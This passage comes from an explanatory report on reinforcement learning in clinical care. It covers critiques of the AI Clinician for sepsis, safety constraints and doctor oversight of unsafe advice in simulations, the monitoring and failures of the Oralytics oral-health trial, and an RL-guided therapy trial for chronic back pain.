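
Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found a warning sign of this kind in the published results, where a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance weighting favours agreement with doctors on simple, stable cases and gives little weight to patients whom the software would have treated differently. Deaths in difficult cases could therefore have little effect on a policy's score if the policy disagreed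 with the doctors' treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug estimate is not comparable with the others because it counts only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician can't share this bias, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. In making the first point, they concede that the method can score a policy on unusually healthy patients. The higher vasopressor doses do not show that the patients who counted most toward the AI Clinician's score were typical. The researchers could have answered more directly by reporting who those patients were and how much weight each one had.

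Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version advised no treatment. This is weaker evidence because, as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out, the rebuilt system was a different model and one patient proves little. The 5,366 patients in its data had also all received both drugs, which left out much of the decision about whether to start treatment.

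The criticism of the four-hour steps is harder to dismiss. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and the drug can restore it within one step. The average for that step may look normal, and the software could learn that patients with normal blood pressure need vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

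Komorowski and colleagues defended the model itself by simulating 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This match shows that the model reproduces the average result of ordinary treatment, but it does not test predictions for treatments that doctors seldom gave, which matter most when the software disagrees with the doctors. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

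In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined some of these rare recommendations. They reproduced the AI Clinician from its published code with 20,090 admissions and found 15 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. In one state, patients had mostly normal readings, and doctors most often chose 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a moderate dose of vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen 6 times out of 632. Even if those were six different patients and all survived, the true death rate with this treatment could be as high as 39%.

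The researchers then read the medical notes of a patient in that state. She was recovering well from heart surgery but had earlier shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and the recommended treatment would probably have raised the risk of more fluid building up. In some simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would first wean a patient off the drugs. Another patient died of respiratory failure with advanced lung cancer but survived in all five simulated courses. These checks cannot measure how often a policy is wrong, but they let doctors find errors that do not show up in an average value.

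### Adding clinical limits to the recommendations

A policy that considers only the patient's current state may recommend no vasopressor at one step and the highest dose at the next. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so an abrupt change can quickly send blood pressure too high or too low. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for such jumps in a related RL model trained on the same Boston database. They then retrained the model with the latest dose change added to the patient's state and a penalty for jumps between zero and the highest dose.

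| | Doctors | Original policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump between zero and the highest dose | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The changes removed about three-quarters of the jumps among the 2,160 test patients, but the retrained policy still made them three times as often as doctors. It also lost about three-quarters of the original policy's estimated advantage over doctors. A hard constraint could prevent the remaining jumps, for instance by letting the software choose only small changes from the current dose. Doctors would need to be able to override the constraint for a patient who suddenly gets worse.

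The study also casts doubt on one argument for the AI Clinician, that death rates were lowest when doctors' doses matched its policy. The same was true of the retrained policy, even though it recommended vasopressors at a very different rate from the original. This may be because both policies tend to agree with doctors about stable patients who need little treatment.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked on the AI Clinician with some of its developers. They asked expert doctors to help define four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors in the Boston records had made them.

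| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

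The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the software. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version recommended 18,929. The retrained version's total was 12% lower than the doctors' but only 6% lower than the original's.

Some of these decisions may have been right. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the data still included some patients at the end of life. An absolute ban could therefore block appropriate care. It might be safer to require a doctor to confirm any recommendation on the list.

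Festor, Jia and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the software safer without much loss of performance, because the software's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. These estimates are hard to believe. If survival still scored 100 points and death −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost everyone survived, and a value of 0 that about half of the doctors' patients died. In the 2018 study, 90-day mortality in the Boston data was 18.9%.

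### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Constraints let some bad advice through, so doctors have to catch it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers wrote all the advice, which was safe for four patients and a large overdose or underdose for the other two. Finally, they asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

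The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts cases in which the doctor would have let the treatment go ahead but asked for a senior opinion. This figure assumes that the senior colleague would have rejected the advice. No senior colleague gave an opinion, so the experiment did not test whether this second check works.

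Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. Doctors also asked more often when the advice was unsafe (57%) than when it was safe (36%). This suggests that access to a senior colleague could be a useful safeguard, if one is available at night and has time to look at the patient.

A colleague can also persuade a doctor to accept unsafe treatment. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it.

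Doctors can stop the system and still be influenced by its advice. The doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of all cases after seeing the advice. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. An audit trail that recorded only whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice would miss this influence, so it would also need to record the dose the doctor had planned beforehand.

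A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, the errors were large, and the doctors had no time pressure. Real wards are busier, and unsafe advice would presumably be rarer, which research on automation complacency suggests may make doctors less watchful. Even if doctors behaved as they did in the experiment, most of the advice they rejected would then be safe. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would reject 83 of them, along with about 2,870 safe ones. The rejection rate would therefore be a poor measure of safety, like the intervention rate of the meal cart's filter.

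### Whether explanations help

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the eye movements of 19 of the doctors in the simulation. The doctors looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe, 962 times on average compared with 704 for safe advice, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Little of it went to the four kinds of explanation on the screen, which included the inputs that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on mortality. Developers often suggest that such explanations could help doctors recognise bad advice.

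The doctors did not clearly look at the explanations more often when the advice was unsafe, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. There was no correlation between how useful they said an explanation was and how much they looked at it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues add that doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice, though this would have been a natural way to investigate it.

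*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on how much advice changes prescriptions. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients described on a computer. For each patient, they saw either no advice, colleagues' doses, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple explanation. The AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, so the explanation added no influence. The experiment did not test whether the explanation improved the doctors' decisions.

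Doctors use the advice selectively. An earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), tested an interface built on the AI Clinician with 24 intensive-care doctors. Most used its advice in some of their decisions, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* (2023).

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared their AI system's advice with the original doctors' decisions in the records of 6,928 patients. The advice was better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 US critical care doctors to make six complex decisions with the system's advice. Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have achieved 31.8%. Doctors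 who saw less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

This is encouraging evidence that doctors can improve on weak advice. The researchers think a questionable recommendation makes doctors reconsider their own assessment. But every doctor in the experiment received one of three kinds of advice, so the experiment does not show whether they would have done better without any advice.

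How staff respond to advice also depends on the type of decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, intensive-care staff found advice irritating when the decision seemed routine, such as whether to treat low blood pressure. They were more open to it when several options seemed reasonable, such as when choosing how much fluid to give. Seeing what colleagues had done led many to question their first choice. Limiting advice to decisions with several reasonable options would interrupt doctors less but leave routine mistakes uncorrected.

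### Evidence from patients

None of these experiments involved real patients, and none of the RL studies described here is a randomised trial in which patients did better because their doctors received the software's advice. Nagendran and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and suitable mainly for generating hypotheses. Another review, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

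The most promising recent result concerns when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors may add to norepinephrine. The OVISS study used RL on several sets of hospital records to learn a rule that starts vasopressin earlier, at a lower dose of norepinephrine and when fewer organs are failing. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reports 19% lower odds of death in hospital than with usual care. If 30% of patients died under usual care, this would correspond to about 26%.

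Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in that report, said that OVISS shows that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes, but not that RL is better than clinicians at these decisions. Because OVISS was observational, even the conclusion about earlier vasopressin depends on the records containing the reasons why some doctors started it sooner. However, doctors can read the rule, and researchers could test it in a randomised trial like any other treatment guideline, without putting learning software on the ward.

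In 2023, Wang, Liu and colleagues published a proof-of-concept trial of RL for managing blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues cite it as an example of AI in high-stakes decisions. Such a trial can show that doctors are able to use the system with real patients, but showing that it reduces complications or deaths takes a larger, longer comparison.

Asking doctors whether the advice looks sensible is a cheaper intermediate step. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a survey that tests whether clinicians can distinguish an AI system's treatment plans from human ones and whether they consider the plans safe. Results are expected in 2026. Such a survey could screen out implausible advice like that found by Ji and colleagues. However, finding that clinicians cannot tell the plans apart would not show that the AI system's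 plans are better than doctors' plans.

Good results on old records don't guarantee better outcomes, even for much simpler software. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on retrospective data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

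## Monitoring a learning toothbrushing coach during a clinical trial

Oralytics, a phone app that coaches people at risk of dental disease, kept learning while people used it. It sent its messages straight to users, whereas a doctor can reject a recommendation from the AI Clinician before it affects a patient. An unwanted message about toothbrushing does little harm, so nobody approved the messages one by one. During a clinical trial in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024, the researchers who built the app relied instead on limits, fallbacks and daily monitoring. They have published an unusually full account of what went wrong.

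### How the software decided when to send a prompt

Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, the software decided whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. Some prompts offered a gift for the participant or for a favourite charity. Others gave feedback on recent brushing or information about dental health.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, list what the software knew at each decision: whether it was morning or evening, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that time, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was the brushing quality that followed, *Q*, minus a cost, *C*, for burdening the user:

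$$R = Q - C,\qquad C=\begin{cases}\xi_1\,[\bar B>b]\,[\bar A>a_1]+\xi_2\,[\bar A>a_2] & \text{if the software sends a prompt}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Brushing quality is in seconds, capped at 180. *B̄* and *Ā* are recent averages of brushing quality and of prompts sent, and *b*, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are thresholds. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. The first penalty, ξ<sub>1</sub> (xi), therefore applies to people who already brush well and have had many prompts, and the second, ξ<sub>2</sub>, applies to anyone who has had too many prompts.

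Suppose each penalty is 15 seconds and both apply to a participant. If a prompt lengthens good brushing from 110 to 120 seconds, the reward is 90 (120 minus 30) with the prompt and 110 without it, so the software learns not to prompt this person. It needs the penalties because it is a contextual bandit, a simple kind of RL that learns which action brings the highest immediate reward in each situation and does not plan ahead. Without them, it would not account for people starting to ignore frequent prompts.

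The software chose actions using a version of Thompson sampling, a method that experiments more when it is less certain. The software keeps a range of plausible values for the benefit of a prompt in each situation. The basic method draws one value at random from that range and sends the prompt if the value is above zero. If the best estimate is a gain of 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, this happens about 69% of the time. If more data narrow the standard deviation to 1, the figure rises to 98%. Oralytics replaced the sharp cut-off at zero with a smooth curve that kept every probability between 20% and 80%.

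Every Sunday morning, the software updated its estimates with data from everyone who had joined so far. It used a single model for all participants because brushing varies so much from day to day that 140 decisions per person provide little to learn from. Trella, Zhang and colleagues later tested this choice in simulations built from the trial data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. They conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is unlikely to matter for dental health. Sharing also creates a risk that one person's corrupted data could change the prompts everyone receives.

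### How many people took part

The papers on Oralytics give different numbers of participants. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* gives a planned enrollment of about 70. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), written while the main trial was still running, also gives 70 for that trial and reports 10 participants in a spring 2023 pilot. A later account from the team says the pilot had nine participants and lasted 35 days. The main trial eventually enrolled 79 people.

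Most analyses use fewer than 79 participants. Trella, Zhang and colleagues left out seven people whose data the system had saved incorrectly, leaving 72. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), a study of when to send prompts, left out four more, one with too few brushing times and three with corrupted data, leaving 68. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, excluded ten of the original 79 because their devices had fallen out of sync with the study's systems and messages arrived outside the 70-day period.

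The trial registry lists 98 participants, according to Syfrah (2022), a website that reproduces registry records. The listed start date of February 2023 suggests that this figure includes the pilot, but the pilot and the main trial together account for only 88 or 89 people.

### Limits and fallbacks

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues call their aim algorithm fidelity, meaning that learning software in a trial has to protect the participants and produce data that scientists can use afterwards. US rules also require researchers to register the design of publicly funded trials in advance. If engineers kept changing the algorithm to deal with faults, other scientists could not tell what the trial had tested. The team therefore decided before the trial how the software should respond to failures.

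The limits on probability helped with both parts of the aim. With 14 decisions a week, they kept the expected number of prompts between about 3 and 11 a week, so no participant would be ignored or pestered for long. They also guaranteed that the data would include decisions with and without a prompt in every kind of situation. The drawback was that the software kept sending some prompts it had learned were useless.

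Staff also checked every day how many prompts each participant was getting, and contacted the engineers if someone had gone a whole week without a prompt or had received one at every decision for a week. Such weeks can happen by chance, so an alert is a reason to investigate but does not prove that something has broken. For example, if the software gave someone a 20% chance of a prompt at every decision, about 4% of weeks would have none.

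The main fallback was a schedule prepared in advance. Every morning, the software chose prompts for 70 days, starting with that day:

- For the current day, it used up-to-date information about the participant.
- For the next 13 days, it reused the latest brushing average and assumed that the person had not opened the app.
- For all later days, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%.

If the central software failed, the phone followed the last schedule it had received. A phone fetched a new schedule only when its owner opened the app, so the least engaged participants got the least personal coaching even when nothing had failed. If they stopped opening the app, their prompts were based on increasingly old information and became random after two weeks.

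If the software could not work out a schedule at all, it randomly decided whether to send each prompt, with a 50% probability of sending it. Stopping, which is the meal cart's fallback, would have left people without coaching. Random scheduling keeps some prompts coming, and analysts can still use the data because they know the probability.

As a third fallback, the software stored records with malformed or missing participant data but left them out of the weekly update to protect the learning process.

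### Red, yellow and green alerts

The team sorted possible problems into three levels before the trial:

| Level | What it covers | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harm to participants' experience or to the usefulness of the data | Far too many prompts, or a failure to save data | Repair at once |
| Yellow | Software unable to learn or to personalise prompts | No current information about a participant | Repair soon, while a fallback fills the gap |
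| Green | Events that analysts need to know about | An undocumented crash or repair | Write down what happened and whom it affected |

A good fallback can lower a problem's severity from red to yellow. For example, if people's phones already hold a schedule of prompts, a crash that would otherwise stop them is less urgent.

The software emailed the engineers when it detected a problem, and staff reviewed a dashboard daily. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that the Oralytics team had to use broad checks because of a tight timetable, such as a single alert for any failed communication with another component. The team built the monitoring in less than two months, but spent more time during the trial tracing the cause of each alert by hand.

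### What failed during the trial

The first of two well-documented failures involved the RL software's requests for data on how each participant used the app. It sent these requests to another component, the main controller, which accepted only a certain number per minute. As more people joined the trial, the software exceeded that number and received an empty response, which it could not read. An automatic check detected the problem and emailed the engineers, who worked with the controller's team on a more efficient way to make the requests. Meanwhile, the software excluded the affected records from its updates.

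Staff found the other failure themselves when, early in the trial, they noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The RL software was working correctly, but the controller had not waited long enough for it to finish everyone's schedule and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed the timeout the next working day.

This failure got past the other safeguards. The schedule stored on the phone presumably did not help, because the latest one it had received was blank. The check for too few prompts was based on what the algorithm had assigned over a week, so it would not have detected prompts that the algorithm assigned but the controller lost. The team classed the incident as green because the fault lay outside the RL software, although it affected participants in the same way as a red problem.

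Trella, Zhang and colleagues list the other incidents by date:

| Problem | Dates | Participants affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL service down | 16–17 November 2023 | 23 | Last schedule on the phone |
| RL service down | 24–25 January 2024 | 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| Database unreadable | 30 October and 17 November 2023 | 1 | Random schedule |
| Database unreadable | 21 February 2024 | 5 | Random schedule |
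| App data missing or unreadable | 25–30 November and 15–16 December 2023 | 1 | Record stored but not used for learning |

The team's final tally, from 2026, lists 15 yellow issues and no red ones. It lists 94 participants as affected by the service outages, more than the trial enrolled, because it counts each person once per day of an outage. The two outages can have affected at most 47 different people. The fallbacks covered 109 of the trial's 5,530 participant-days, or about 2%.

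The count of zero red issues is less reliable. The researchers' examples of red issues include failing to store data and failing to recognise that someone has left the trial. Yet the system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, and ten participants received messages outside their 70 days. These problems affected up to 17 of the 79 participants. The count may omit them because the faults arose in other components or were discovered only later.

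### A second monitored trial

Many of the same researchers then monitored MiWaves, an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. Its trial followed 122 participants for 30 days each in spring 2024. The software decided twice a day whether to send a prompt and updated its policy daily. Its reward measured engagement with the app, on the assumption that engaged users would use less cannabis. The reward could therefore be high even if cannabis use did not fall.

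The MiWaves team had more time and automated its red alerts. One alert went off if more than 80% of participants received a prompt at the same decision point, and another if more than 80% did not. The cloud computer twice ran short of memory, which crashed the RL software and disrupted the controller. This failure did the most damage, and the team had not planned for it. Engineers added memory and a new alert, which later warned them once before memory ran out again.

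Another fault appeared on the first day. Staff had removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody updated the RL software's list, so some people received decisions meant for others. The engineers corrected this within a day. The team classed the mix-up as yellow, although it affected what participants received.

The MiWaves figures also depend on how the team groups events. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues write that three yellow issues triggered fallbacks, but the team's tally lists three red issues, one yellow issue and two uses of a fallback, which affected 37 participants. Such counts are a poor basis for comparing two systems' reliability unless both teams define an issue the same way.

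All the evidence on monitoring in these trials comes from the developers, and neither trial had an unmonitored comparison. In a 2024 version of their paper, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that without monitoring, critical issues "would have gone undetected and unresolved". In the 2026 version, they wrote only that a lack of monitoring could lead to critical issues, which fits the evidence better. The stored schedules fairly clearly helped, because they gave phones prompts to deliver while the RL service was down. It is unknown how much sooner the alerts led to repairs.

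A monitoring system can be tested without running an unmonitored trial, which would be hard to justify. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, suggest stress-testing the monitoring system to see whether it consistently catches failures. Engineers could introduce faults into a copy of the coaching system, including blank schedules and incorrectly saved data, and count how many the monitoring system detects.

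### Records that let a reviewer replay a decision

Past decisions are harder to explain when the policy changes every week. Ghosh and colleagues call a deployed system reproducible if the same inputs and model state give the same decision, and they recommend testing this by replaying logged cases. Their recommendations also draw on HeartSteps, an app that decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity.

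To replay an Oralytics decision, a reviewer needs the participant's data, the policy version, the probability of a prompt, the random seed, the action and the code version. The seed is a number that makes a random-number generator repeat a sequence. An entry might show policy 17, a probability of 0.62, seed 418 and the action "send". The reviewer loads policy 17 with that day's code, enters the participant's data and checks that the probability comes out at 0.62. The reviewer then uses the seed to reproduce the random draw. If the draw is 0.37, which is below 0.62, the software should send the prompt.

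The records also need to separate what was assumed from what was true. A schedule made ten days earlier might have assumed that a participant had not opened the app when in fact they had. Oralytics stored the assumed value so that the decision could be replayed, and the true value so that the algorithm could learn from the result. It also saved the raw brushing data behind each reward, because the trial's main analysis concerns brushing quality, whereas the reward also includes a penalty for prompts.

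Some of this information is impossible to recover later. An update to a phone's operating system may force engineers to change the code during a trial, which makes the old probabilities difficult to reconstruct. Ghosh and colleagues add that software running on a phone or watch may lack the space for a full log. Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps largely avoided this problem by running most of the algorithm in the cloud.

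### Why the probability of each prompt matters

The saved probabilities also let analysts estimate whether prompts work. As an invented example, suppose that a prompt always adds 10 seconds of good brushing, and that the software sends most prompts to people who have been brushing poorly. Each row covers 1,000 decisions:

| Recent brushing | Probability of a prompt | Prompts sent | Brushing after a prompt | Brushing without a prompt |
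|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 800 | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Good | 20% | 200 | 110 seconds | 100 seconds |

Average brushing is 62 seconds after a prompt and 88 seconds without one, so prompts appear to reduce brushing by 26 seconds. This comparison has the same confounding that affects hospital records.

Analysts can correct for it by dividing each result by the probability of the action that led to it. With *A* equal to 1 if the software sent a prompt and 0 if it did not, and π for the probability of sending one, a simple estimate of the average effect over *n* decisions is

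$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{A_iQ_i}{\pi_i}-\frac{(1-A_i)Q_i}{1-\pi_i}\right).$$

In the example, the first part averages 80 seconds and the second 70, so the difference is the true effect of 10 seconds. With hospital records, analysts have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each dose, and may not know all the doctors' reasons. Here the software made the random choice itself, so its log holds the exact probability.

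The limits of 20% and 80% also help because, under the formula, they keep any result from counting more than five times as much as it would unweighted. Without them, if the software sent prompts in some situation only 1% of the time, a single brushing session could count 100 times as much.

### Whether the software learned and people brushed better

After the trial, Trella, Zhang and colleagues examined whether the software had learned when prompts help. Its estimates drifted up or down over the months, but random choices alone can produce such drift. So for each of 16 situations, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, and compared the simulated drift with the drift in the real trial.

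The software had learned that a prompt helps in the evening when the participant has recently averaged about 28 seconds of good brushing, has received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning when the participant has been brushing well, has received more prompts and has opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

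This is reasonable evidence that the software picked up some real patterns. It is weaker than evidence from a new experiment, because the simulated participants came from models fitted to the same 72 people, and because random variation could look like learning in some of the 16 situations tested. The analysis also does not measure whether the learned policy led to better brushing than random prompts would have.

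*Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the trial's registration, lists the main question as whether sending a prompt improves brushing compared with not sending one. The researchers left this analysis for later and do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The trial can estimate the short-term effect of a prompt, but not the effect of the whole programme, because every participant used the app.

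Gullapalli and colleagues have since found that many prompts came too late to affect brushing. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first. The schedule relied on the usual brushing times that participants had given at the start, but many people's habits were different or changed. The monitoring raised no alert because the system was working as designed. Late prompts also make it harder for the software to learn, since they make prompting look less effective than it could be.

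A follow-up trial began in January 2026. Researchers plan to enrol 230 adults and compare digital coaching with ordinary brushing instructions over 19 weeks, with the main results due after May 2027, according to Syfrah. The new version learns each person's brushing times and adjusts the timing of prompts. Among the first 20 participants to finish, the planned prompt fell within the three hours before brushing 59% of the time, compared with 49% when based on the brushing times participants had reported. The system now has a fixed 50% chance of sending each prompt. If the coached group brushes better, that will support the coaching programme as a whole, but it will not show whether Thompson sampling in the first trial selected good times to send prompts.

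## Sharing out therapists' time in chronic pain care

Oralytics could only send a prompt or stay silent, but in a trial with US veterans who had chronic back pain, RL software decided each week whether a patient would speak to a therapist and for how long. The treatment was cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to cope with pain by changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. Piette, Krein and colleagues wrote in the trial's protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (2016), that only half of the patients in the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system had access to a trained CBT therapist. They wanted to find out whether software could spread therapists' time over more patients without making the treatment less effective.

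### How the software chose a session

Every patient had a ten-week course with a manual on eight coping skills and a walking goal 10% above the previous week's average. In the RL group, an automated phone call each day asked about steps, pain, sleep, mood and practice of the skills. Once a week, the software used some of the answers to pick one of three sessions:

| Session | What the therapist does | Cost in the reward |
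|---|---|---|
| Automated call | Records a few minutes of personal feedback | 0 |
| 15-minute call | Encourages the patient and discusses obstacles to practice | 0.02 |
| 45-minute call | Works through problems with the skills and walking goals | 0.06 |

The costs come from Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, who reanalysed the trial's data. They give the reward as

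$$R = S + P - c,$$

where *S* is the change in daily steps, *P* is the patient's answers on how much pain interfered with daily life, and *c* is the cost of the session. *S* and *P* each range from 0 to 0.5. The protocol had planned to reward steps alone because a pedometer measures them objectively. That reward would have counted a patient who walked further in worse pain as a success.

A 45-minute call is worth choosing only if it raises *S* + *P* by at least 0.06 more than an automated call does, which is 12% of the full range of either *S* or *P*. This threshold is a judgement about how much improvement justifies the therapist's time, and Gajane and colleagues warn that an extreme value could determine every decision by itself.

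The software used LinUCB, an algorithm that predicts the reward of each option and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(a)=\hat R(a)+\alpha\,\sigma(a).$$

Here *R̂* is the predicted reward for session *a*, σ (sigma) is the uncertainty of the prediction, and α sets how much the algorithm experiments. Suppose the software predicts 0.44 for an automated call and 0.43 for a 45-minute call, with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.15. With α at 0.3, the scores are 0.455 and 0.475, so the patient gets the long call, partly because the software has more to learn from it. Once both uncertainties have fallen to 0.05, the automated call has the higher score.

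### What the software could not decide or see

The software could choose only among the three sessions, so it could not end treatment, change a patient's medication or leave anyone without a weekly session. Under the protocol, everyone started with a long call, and a panel of experts could restrict later choices. For example, Piette and colleagues suggested a rule giving two long calls to any patient whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row.

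If a patient stopped answering the daily calls or reported an implausible jump in steps, the software was designed to keep that patient on the more intensive sessions, up to a long call every week. This uses more therapist time but is safer than assuming that a silent patient is well. The software had the data it needed for 94% of decisions, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022).

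LinUCB is a contextual bandit, like the Oralytics software, so it could not account for the risk that a patient who got an automated call this week would drop out next month. Gajane and colleagues list its eight inputs, which cover pain, sleep, steps, skill practice and the session number, but not mood. The software could therefore treat a patient who kept walking while becoming depressed the same as one who was doing well.

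The choice of inputs can also affect some groups more than others. Gajane and colleagues simulated 50,000 patient interactions with different sets of inputs. With all eight inputs, the average reward was 0.457 for women and 0.446 for men. Without the two questions about pain interference, it fell to 0.416 for women and 0.434 for men. Women made up only 12.5% of the patients, or about 21 people, so the simulation is weak evidence about women with chronic pain in general.

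Therapists had a fuller view of each patient because, under the protocol, they were to review the patient's daily reports before each short call and mention recent changes in the feedback they recorded for automated calls. Patients could also leave a message for the therapist. A human therefore followed each patient's progress even in weeks without a conversation. The therapists' work carried less risk than it would in ordinary care, because the trial excluded people who were suicidal, severely depressed or psychotic. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, a copy of the trial's registration, adds substance use disorders to the exclusions.

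### Whether the whole service helps

The trial enrolled 278 patients at two VA health systems. The software allocated sessions for 168 of them, and the other 110 had the standard course of ten 45-minute therapist calls. Piette's team published the results in 2022, and Healio reports these differences:

| Outcome | Sessions chosen by RL | Standard course |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
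| Clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |
| Completed all weekly sessions | 82% | 57% |

The main outcome was the score on the Roland-Morris Disability Questionnaire, which lists 24 everyday difficulties caused by back pain. A higher score means more disability. After three months, the RL group scored 0.72 points lower than the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.06 points lower to 0.62 points higher.

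The researchers designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. They set the margin at 2 points, the smallest difference they considered clinically important. To pass, the new treatment must be less than 2 points worse across the whole confidence interval. An interval from 1 point better to 2.5 points worse would fail, even though its midpoint is only 0.75 points worse.

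The trial passed easily, since the RL service was at most 0.62 points worse anywhere in the interval. At six months, the RL group's advantage grew to 1.24 points, with an interval from zero to 2.48 points. This is borderline evidence that the RL service was better, and the average difference was still less than 2 points.

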